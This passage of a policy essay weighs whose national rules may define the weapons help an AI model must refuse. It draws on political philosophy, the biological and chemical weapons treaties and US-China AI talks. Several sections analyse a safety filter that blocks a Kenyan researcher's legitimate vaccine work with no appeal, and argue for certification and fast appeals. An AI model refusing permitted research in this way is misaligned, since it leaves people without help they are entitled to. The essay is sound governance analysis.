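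People abroad can have a say in a definition without having an equal vote. Abizadeh would give foreigners more influence over border policy the more they need the option of entry, and would perhaps give citizens the most. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* likewise ties inclusion to people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. By that measure, the researcher has a much stronger claim to a say than a tourist who asked about the virus out of curiosity, and the people whose lives might depend on her vaccine may have an even stronger one. According to the summary of Goodin's 2007 article, the fallback without a global electorate would be for international law to entitle affected outsiders to compensation. For the researcher, the most useful compensation would be supervised access to the help that the filter blocks.

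### Rules that help people act on their own reasons

On Joseph Raz's account, a rule-maker can have authority over someone who never had a vote. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and later work, he argues roughly as follows:

1. A rule should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who are to follow it.
2. A person will sometimes act on those reasons more successfully by following a rule than by relying on her own judgment.
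3. In some matters, getting the right result is more important than deciding for oneself.
4. When all this is true, the rule-maker has authority over that person in that matter, whoever chose the rule-maker.

The researcher already has strong reasons not to start an outbreak or teach anyone else how to start one. A developer that has tested its model and watched thousands of people try to misuse it may know better than she does which answers are dangerous. Preventing the release of a pathogen also clearly matters more than the freedom to decide for oneself.

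Suppose 100 hazardous questions arise in laboratory work. A student relying on his own judgment would get 30 wrong, the filter 10, and the experienced researcher 3. If all mistakes are equally serious, the filter has authority over the student but not over the researcher. If each of the filter's mistakes delays work by a week but one of hers could infect a town, she may still do better to follow the filter. Raz accepts that authority varies in this way by person and by subject.

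His test fits her situation imperfectly, because the filter exists to stop attackers the developer can't distinguish from her, not to correct her judgment. Similarly, an honest air passenger would never bomb the plane, but she has good reason to accept a search if searching everyone is the best way to stop someone who would. The researcher can have the same reason to accept screening. But this reasoning also implies that screening should let honest people through once they have shown who they are, and a filter that gives a Kenyan laboratory no way to do so fails that requirement.

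Raz's account of authority works better for developers than for users. A company may want to keep its model from helping terrorists and still relax its safeguards because a rival has done so. A rule that binds both companies lets each act on the reason it already had without losing customers to the other. The EU's rules may therefore have more authority, in Raz's sense, over Anthropic than over anyone who uses its models.

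Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, objects that good reasons to follow someone's instructions don't give that person a right to obedience. A patient might be healthier if she did everything a doctor said, but she wouldn't wrong the doctor by ignoring the advice. This objection seems right in the researcher's case. Experts in Brussels may know more about biological weapons than she does, which gives her a reason to listen to them. But their expertise doesn't explain why they, rather than equally competent experts in Nairobi, should decide what she may learn.

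### Legitimacy without a world parliament

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane ask how bodies such as the World Trade Organization can be legitimate when most of the people they affect never voted for them. They argue that there is no world democracy, and that people would lose important benefits if they withheld support from every international body until there was one. Government consent isn't enough to make these bodies legitimate either, because weak states often can't realistically refuse and many governments don't represent their people. They conclude that an institution can be legitimate without being fully democratic if it avoids serious injustice, does more good than the feasible alternatives and keeps to its own declared aims, because even outsiders then have a reason to support it.

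They call these conditions minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and integrity. They also require the continuing consent of democratic states, and enough openness for outsiders to check the institution's claims and contest its goals. The standard was made for people who live under rules they could not vote on, so it suits the researcher's question well, even though it wasn't written for national laws.

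The weapons texts pass the test of minimal moral acceptability fairly easily, because declining to give advice on cell cultures does not violate anyone's basic rights. However, a filter that blocked vaccine work during an epidemic and allowed no appeal would come close to violating them.

Comparative benefit depends on the alternative. Without the EU code and California's law, developers would write and check their own rules, with no duty to test their models or publish anything. People in Nairobi are as vulnerable to a pathogen as people in Lyon, so they probably gain from the testing that the code requires. Another feasible alternative is the same code with a way for foreign laboratories to get access, which would keep most of the protection and hinder researchers less. Buchanan and Keohane don't require an institution to be the best possible one, so this is a reason to improve the code,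 not proof that it is illegitimate.

It is too early to judge the Commission's integrity, because its enforcement powers are only a few months old. If it goes years without examining any company's CBRN tier, outsiders would be right to conclude that the protection is mostly nominal. China's Framework 1.0 promises no enforcement, so China can't be accused of breaking such a promise. But the framework declares that AI should benefit humanity, and a Kenyan can hold China to that.

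California's law is the strongest on openness, although it otherwise requires the least of developers. The researcher in Nairobi can read the published frameworks and may find the limit that led to her request being refused. The EU code would not guarantee that she could do this.

None of the three texts has the consent of democratic states outside the jurisdiction that issued it. The EU's 27 governments approved the AI Act for their own citizens, and Kenya's government had no part in it. By Buchanan and Keohane's full standard, each text is at best a reasonable stopgap for people abroad, who may support it for now and still demand a say in revising it.

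### How far near-universal agreement goes

A shorter argument for refusing without asking anyone is that almost everybody rejects weapons that kill large numbers of people indiscriminately. Kenya has joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and the researcher herself doesn't want strangers to make them. A rule that enforces what people already accept doesn't impose a foreign will on them, so their consent is unnecessary.

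Abizadeh would resist the last step, because he distinguishes between a law that could be justified to everyone and a law that people had a real chance to help make. Even perfectly just laws would lack democratic legitimacy if an enlightened autocrat issued them.

For the core ban, this objection has little force. Goodin, who would give everyone on earth a vote, holds that some matters lie beyond any vote. A democracy can't endorse genocide without contradicting the reasons for having votes. If no electorate could authorise help with a massacre, there is little point in asking one for permission to refuse that help. *Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* describes Kant's principle that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. This principle leads to the same result, because releasing nerve gas in a station can't coexist with everyone's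 freedom, and someone who prevents it takes away nothing that the attacker was entitled to.

Governments agree less about nuclear weapons, which nine states possess and several regard as essential to their safety. But nearly all governments accept that private groups should not have them, which is enough to justify refusing a terrorist's request.

Thresholds are harder, because people who agree that an attack would be horrific can still disagree about when to refuse. Under a simple rule, an AI would refuse when *pH > B*, where *p* is the chance that an answer leads to a disaster, *H* is the number of people the disaster would kill, and *B* is the number of lives the answer would be expected to save through medicine. Suppose that *p* is one in ten million and *H* is 10,000, so that *pH* is 0.001. In France, where Rift Valley fever is not an everyday concern, an answer about growing the virus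 might save 0.0001 lives on average, so the AI would refuse. In Kenya, where the vaccine would be used, the same answer might save 0.002 lives, so the AI would help.

The figures are invented, but they show why a threshold that suits Europe may not suit East Africa even if everyone shares the same values. They don't show that Kenya should set the threshold alone, because if the virus escaped or the technique spread, many of the 10,000 deaths might occur in Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia or France. Kenyan officials also have their own reasons to underestimate that danger.

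Research exceptions require someone to decide which laboratories are safe to help, and a rule against helping attackers doesn't settle that. Under Anthropic's verification programme, the decision falls to an American company, which may find Kenyan credentials hard to check. A Kenyan researcher can share all the values behind the rule and still object to being denied help because of where she is based.

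Exemptions for a state's own military have the weakest support in common opinion. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity, but this doesn't permit biological or chemical weapons, since the treaties bind the United States too. The exclusion probably matters most for nuclear work and for defensive research on pathogens. An American defence laboratory studying Rift Valley fever may fall outside the definition while a public laboratory in Nairobi falls inside it. The United States may have good reasons for the exclusion, including oversight of its own laboratories. But a government can't justify an exception for itself by citing humanity's agreement to the ban, because humanity never discussed the exception.

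### People who might die under a lax definition

A national definition can also harm people abroad by being too lax. Suppose a developer's home state has a definition that doesn't cover a model able to guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, so the developer publishes the model's parameters. Someone then uses a copy to kill 200 people in Mombasa. Like the researcher who never consented to the strict definition, the victims never consented to the lax one.

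The objection that a rule is illegitimate merely because outsiders had no say in it also applies to leaving a danger unregulated, since a government that does so makes a decision for people abroad without asking them. Whether or not the EU, the United States and China regulate, some people will live with a risk or a restriction they never chose.

The all-subjected principle works badly in this case. The attacker used force against the people in Mombasa, but the state that permitted the model did not, so on Abizadeh's premises the victims had no claim to a say in that state's law. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the principle needs to be supplemented by the all-affected principle and might best be treated as part of it. The Mombasa case is a strong reason to agree, because a theory of who deserves a hearing on weapons rules should not leave out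 the people the weapons would kill.

The eventual victims can't vote as victims, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Goodin discusses a similar problem with future generations, who can't vote today. Parents can speak for their children because they know and love them, but nobody has that relationship with strangers. He suggests writing duties towards future generations into public policy and perhaps appointing a commissioner who can complain when a government neglects those duties. The EU could give someone in the AI Office a similar role for harm outside the Union, which is easy to overlook because the EU's definition of systemic risk is tied to the Union market.

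Miller distinguishes between inflicting harm and failing to remedy harm that has other causes. A government that orders a developer to refuse the researcher blocks her itself, while a government that permits a risky model only fails to stop a murderer. This gives her complaint some extra weight, but not enough to outweigh hundreds of deaths. The distinction is also less clear than it looks, because a government that permits a release may be helping an industry it wants to promote.

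Victims of an attack could lose their lives, but so could people who catch Rift Valley fever while the vaccine is late, so the risk of death alone does not give the victims priority. A better reason for treating the two complaints differently is that some mistakes are reversible. A developer can loosen a filter on a hosted model within days of learning that it blocks legitimate work, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to help attackers. This supports caution before releasing a model's weights. For hosted models, it supports a fast appeal process more than a permanently strict filter.

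### Whether elected authors have a better claim

Unlike Chinese officials, European and American officials answer to voters. The strongest argument that this should matter to a Kenyan is that voters, courts and a free press push officials to find and correct their mistakes, and foreigners can use these checks too. The researcher can quote California's published frameworks back at a company, ask a member of the European Parliament to raise her case, or give the story to a journalist in Paris. She could also write to TC260 in Beijing, but if the committee ignored her, no opposition party or independent court could press it for an answer.

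The strongest reply is that an election legitimates a law only for the people who could vote in it. Kenyans can't vote in Strasbourg, Sacramento or Beijing, so for them all three texts come from foreign rulers, and Abizadeh's point about the enlightened autocrat applies to each. Elections may even make things worse for outsiders, because a European politician could lose office over an attack in Lyon but not over a vaccine that reached Kenya late. Chinese officials can add that they want the United Nations, where Kenya has a vote, to take the main role in governing AI.

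Both arguments are incomplete. China's support for the United Nations would count for more if China had submitted its own framework to other countries before issuing it. The Western texts have the strongest democratic backing where they are vaguest. European legislators voted on systemic risk, but not on the CBRN entry or the companies' tiers. California's legislators did vote on "expert-level assistance", but they represent about one American in nine. No legislature voted on the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models.

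Elections therefore give the EU and the American states no mandate over the researcher, but they do make it somewhat more likely that she can find out why the model refused her and get the decision changed. That advantage shrinks when the decisive limit is in a confidential company document, because voters can't see it either. The advantage hardly matters for the core ban, which would be just as sound if TC260 alone had written it. It matters most for thresholds and exceptions, where even well-meaning drafters will make mistakes and somebody has to be able to point them out.

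Regulators could give people abroad a limited say without a world parliament. For example, the EU could ask developers to accept laboratories certified by another country's biosafety officials, such as Kenya's, and to answer appeals within a fixed number of days. Kenya would then decide which of its researchers to vouch for, and the filter would still apply to everyone else. Other countries would want the right to inspect the certified laboratories and suspend a careless certifier, because a mistake in Kenya could kill people elsewhere.

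## Whether states could agree on one definition

Kenya's biosafety officials could vouch for a laboratory more easily if their government and the developer's first agreed on what the filter should prevent. Governments agreed on much of this for the worst weapons decades before chatbots were available. Kenya, China, the United States and every EU member belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and a 2004 Security Council resolution binds every UN member.

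### What the weapons treaties already forbid

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no list of forbidden germs. A public health laboratory may hold a few vials of anthrax, but not a tonne. The Chemical Weapons Convention works similarly. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It has remained useful because it also covers agents that nobody had made when diplomats wrote it.

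Both conventions forbid states from helping others with banned weapons, but the chemical convention's ban is wider. Article III of the biological convention bars a state from transferring the agents it covers to "any recipient whatsoever", but its clause on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. Advice to a terrorist cell fits better under Article IV, which requires each state to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. Under the chemical convention, a state may not assist "anyone", "in any way", to do what the convention forbids, and it must make the same acts a crime for people on its territory and for its own citizens abroad.

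If a ministry ran a chatbot that taught a militia to make sarin, the state would be in breach. A private company's answers are not normally acts of the state. In that case, a breach would depend on whether the state did enough to prevent the help, and neither convention specifies how much is enough.

Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws against non-state actors who make, acquire, transport or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against anyone who assists or finances them. A non-state actor is a person or body acting without the lawful authority of any state. The resolution also covers means of delivery, which it limits to missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry such weapons. States must also control "related materials", which include technology. A government could therefore treat some AI models, or some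 of their answers, as technology under the resolution, but only once a multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers them.

| Weapon | The two conventions | Resolution 1540 | Other agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes, for non-state actors | |
| Nuclear | No | Yes, for non-state actors | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Radiological | No | Not named | A 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism, which covers people who intend to kill, injure or do serious damage |
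| Missiles | Only as carriers of the banned agents | Only if specially designed to carry the three kinds of weapon | A voluntary export regime that China has not joined |
| Malicious software | No | No | Cybercrime conventions of 2001 and 2024, which cover hacking tools supplied with criminal intent |

States could borrow from existing law on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to write a common definition of AI weapons assistance. Covering radiological weapons would take some extra drafting, because states never concluded the treaty against them that the United States and the Soviet Union proposed in 1979. States would have much less law to borrow from for missiles with ordinary warheads, which TC260 names, or for cyberattacks, which the European, Californian and Chinese texts all cover in some form.

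### What a developer can't learn from the treaties

Inspectors can compare the amount of a chemical at a suspect plant with the plant's orders, which helps to show what the chemical is for. A model has no equivalent amount to check, and a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist can use the same file of parameters. The nearest equivalent is probably the level of detail in the model's answers, which is a poor guide to purpose.

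A developer needs to know how capable a model may be before it requires safeguards, and whom it may help. The model in the earlier example raises a novice's chance of growing a pathogen from 1 to 6 per cent. Article IV of the biological convention obliges the model's home state to take "any necessary measures" of prevention, but two governments could read the article in good faith and disagree about whether it requires them to stop the release.

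The Biological Weapons Convention supports both researchers who want an AI model's help and developers who filter its answers. Under Article X, states undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. Kenya could cite this article if an American model refused to help a researcher in Nairobi with a vaccine against Rift Valley fever. Kenya would have trouble winning, because the article binds the United States and not the developer, and American officials could reply that they had blocked nothing.

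### Three places to negotiate

China wants the United Nations to be the "main channel" of global AI governance, in the words of Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping asking in July for "a consensus-based global governance framework" that would, among other things, prevent abuse and malicious use. The report is a collection of such statements, and MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for limits on AI, has an interest in showing that China would cooperate. "Malicious use" could include weapons assistance, but it is much vaguer than the entry TC260 wrote in 2024.

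The United Nations offers several forums. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, neither of which can make binding rules. The states in the Biological Weapons Convention could agree on how Articles III and IV apply to AI models at a review conference, the next of which is due by 2027. Kenya would have the same formal say as China, but these conferences decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. The Security Council can act much faster, and could adopt a successor to Resolution 1540 that binds all states if none of its five permanent members vetoed it.

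President Trump rejects that kind of rule. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration prefers to talk to Beijing directly. That preference largely fits with his opposition, because a bilateral understanding gives no other country a vote and either side can drop it.

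The EU offers its code of practice as a starting point for shared standards. Large American developers have signed it, and it describes testing in far more detail than anything the United States or China has proposed for joint use. But the code is based on a statute about the EU market, and the US administration has accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The United States could more easily accept the code's test methods under another name than endorse the code itself.

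### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. After a two-year gap, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

In Washington that September, the United States and China agreed that their talks would take the form of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments published statements, which The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* found similar apart from the name of the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's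 *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

On 21 September, a day after a 12-hour negotiation with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would next define shared protocols for critical threats. These included uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons by non-state actors, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. After the summit, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said more broadly that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", in the words of The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). News reports of the published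 terms include neither point.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange, if it happened, would be directly relevant to weapons assistance.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its readout, China promised greater cooperation on AI, while the American side had not yet published a readout when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, but VOA found no such agreement in the written statements. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026),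 Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. A day later Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

In a joint declaration from Shenzhen, the Chinese, Russian and American leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing nuclear proliferation, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The declaration does not commit them to control what AI models tell people about nuclear weapons.

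The incident channel would probably miss most weapons assistance. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in the same article, expects them to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm. If a user obtained instructions for a nerve agent but did not use them, the incident would probably go unreported, as it would under the EU code's deadlines.

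### Liu Chong's shared vocabulary

Shortly after the September summit, Liu Chong proposed that China and the United States begin with a common language for risk. Liu directs a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR, a Chinese international relations institute linked to the Ministry of State Security. Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026), a Korean report citing the South China Morning Post, explains his reasoning.

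Liu thinks AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He would replace abstract red lines with a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. The two countries would need terms and criteria that officials, companies and researchers on both sides understand in the same way, but they would not need to adopt the same industrial policy or share their core technology or model parameters. He wants them to settle what level of autonomy is dangerous, which behaviour by a model counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. He also wants American companies, most of whose leading models are closed, to take the lead in disclosing risks.

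None of Liu's examples concerns weapons, but his method would apply to them. Governments could agree on who counts as a novice, which laboratory tasks stand in for making a pathogen, and what tools the comparison group may use. A Chinese and an American laboratory could then test the same model and report the same figures, even if their governments drew different conclusions.

Recent diplomacy supports his view that words come first. Wang Yi reported an agreement to prevent "misuse". At the 2024 talks, according to ABC News' *US cites 'misuse' of AI by China and others*, American officials had complained of misuse "including by the PRC", applying the word to the Chinese government's own conduct. One side could take a joint promise to prevent misuse to mean stopping terrorists, while the other took it to mean restraining the first side's police.

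Agreeing on terms is slow, however. Tsinghua University and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on terminology, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a Tsinghua collection. The scholars' reports are useful preparation, but almost seven years of talks have not produced an official glossary.

Governments could also agree on a vocabulary without prohibiting anything. Two governments could agree that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 to 6 per cent and still let its developer publish the parameters. Liu's dynamic system would then have little left to adjust.

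His claim that fixed lines go out of date is true only of some lines. A limit of 10²⁶ training operations will become less meaningful every year as developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. The ban on biological weapons has lasted more than half a century, through the invention of genetic engineering and cheap DNA synthesis, because it depends on purpose rather than technique. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the statement in their accounts, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. They didn't have to define AI first, but the promise was easy to make because neither side wanted to hand the decision to a machine and neither has to prove that it hasn't.

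The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how to combine the two approaches. Its general ban is fixed, and an annex lists particular chemicals for declaration and inspection. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, member states added that family of chemicals to the annex. The ban already covered Novichok as a weapon, and the amendment specified which chemicals inspectors and companies should look for. A text on AI could likewise fix the forbidden result and leave the tests and figures to an annex. Liu's vocabulary would be a good first draft of the annex, but it can't replace the ban.

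### The states outside the room

Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump described the guardrails as something for "the two of us". Neither remark gives Kenya much of a role. The EU, which wrote the most detailed text on the subject, is not part of the dialogue either.

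China says its AI dialogue with the United States does not conflict with its support for the United Nations, according to Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The claim is plausible if the two governments take their draft to other countries while it can still be changed, and much less plausible if they present a finished text.

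People in Nairobi and Mombasa would benefit considerably from a bilateral agreement even if nobody consulted them, because the two governments can together bind the developers of most leading hosted models, and of many open-weight models before release. But the agreement would also leave the researcher with fewer alternatives, which would strengthen her claim to a say in it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partly encouraging precedent. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Mexico and other states won additions, including a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The General Assembly commended the treaty the following year, and nearly every country eventually joined. Many of them now complain that the nuclear powers have not done what they agreed to do.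 A government offered a similar exchange on AI would be wise to ask for a commitment it can check, such as a deadline for answering a certified laboratory's appeal, instead of a general promise to share benefits.

Resolution 1540 is a weaker precedent on this point. Several governments objected in 2004 that 15 Council members were making law for everyone else. They tolerated the resolution largely because most of them had already accepted the underlying bans by joining the treaties. Governments have not given similar consent to a capability threshold.

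### What a minimal text would contain

A common text could leave most national rules alone. To give a developer an answer, it would need roughly these provisions:

1. The text covers biological and chemical weapons as the conventions define them, and nuclear and radiological weapons sought by anyone who lacks a state's lawful authority.
2. Each state must stop developers under its authority from supplying models that give substantial help with developing, making, acquiring or using these weapons.
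3. Developers of the most capable models must test them before release on agreed tasks, with novices and with trained people, against a comparison group that has no AI model.
4. If the result exceeds a limit in the annex, the developer may not publish the parameters, and may offer the model as a hosted service only with safeguards that outside testers have tried to break.
5. States may certify laboratories for wider access, and other states may inspect them. Developers must answer appeals by a fixed date.
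6. States must tell one another about serious near misses as well as attacks.
7. Experts review the annex every year, and the member states vote on changes.

The first provision avoids the question of what each country's military may do. Nuclear states could continue their lawful work, and defensive research on pathogens would stay legal. The provision leaves out conventional missiles and malicious software, on which existing law gives little help. Governments use cyber weapons themselves and have never agreed to give them up. Bessent mentioned cyber and biological weapons in the same sentence, but negotiators would probably fail to agree on either if they insisted on settling both together.

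The third provision measures each model against a baseline of no AI, which prevents developers from treating each small step as harmless. Suppose that a novice has a 1 per cent chance of success without AI, and that each of five successive models raises that chance by one percentage point. The fifth model adds only one point compared with the fourth, but five points compared with no AI.

Talks would most likely fail over the fourth provision. The annex would need a number for uplift, and no government has published one. The provision would also restrict open release, which Chinese developers rely on, and impose a mandatory check that the American order of June 2026 expressly does not authorise. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. In The Straits Times' preview of the November talks, Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable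 future".

Compliance might be easier to check than it was for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Any government can download an open-weight AI model and test it, using tasks with harmless organisms so that the test does not reveal anything dangerous to a rival. Hosted models are harder to test because a foreign tester normally has access to them only with their safeguards on, and would need the developer's cooperation to measure what they can do without those safeguards.

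The first two provisions require little that the treaties don't already imply, and the American and Chinese governments could include them in a leaders' statement without agreeing on any number. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A one-sentence joint commitment there to prevent AI models from helping non-state actors obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons would be the first written undertaking between the two countries on weapons assistance. Developers would still not know whether a rise from 1 to 6 per cent was too much.
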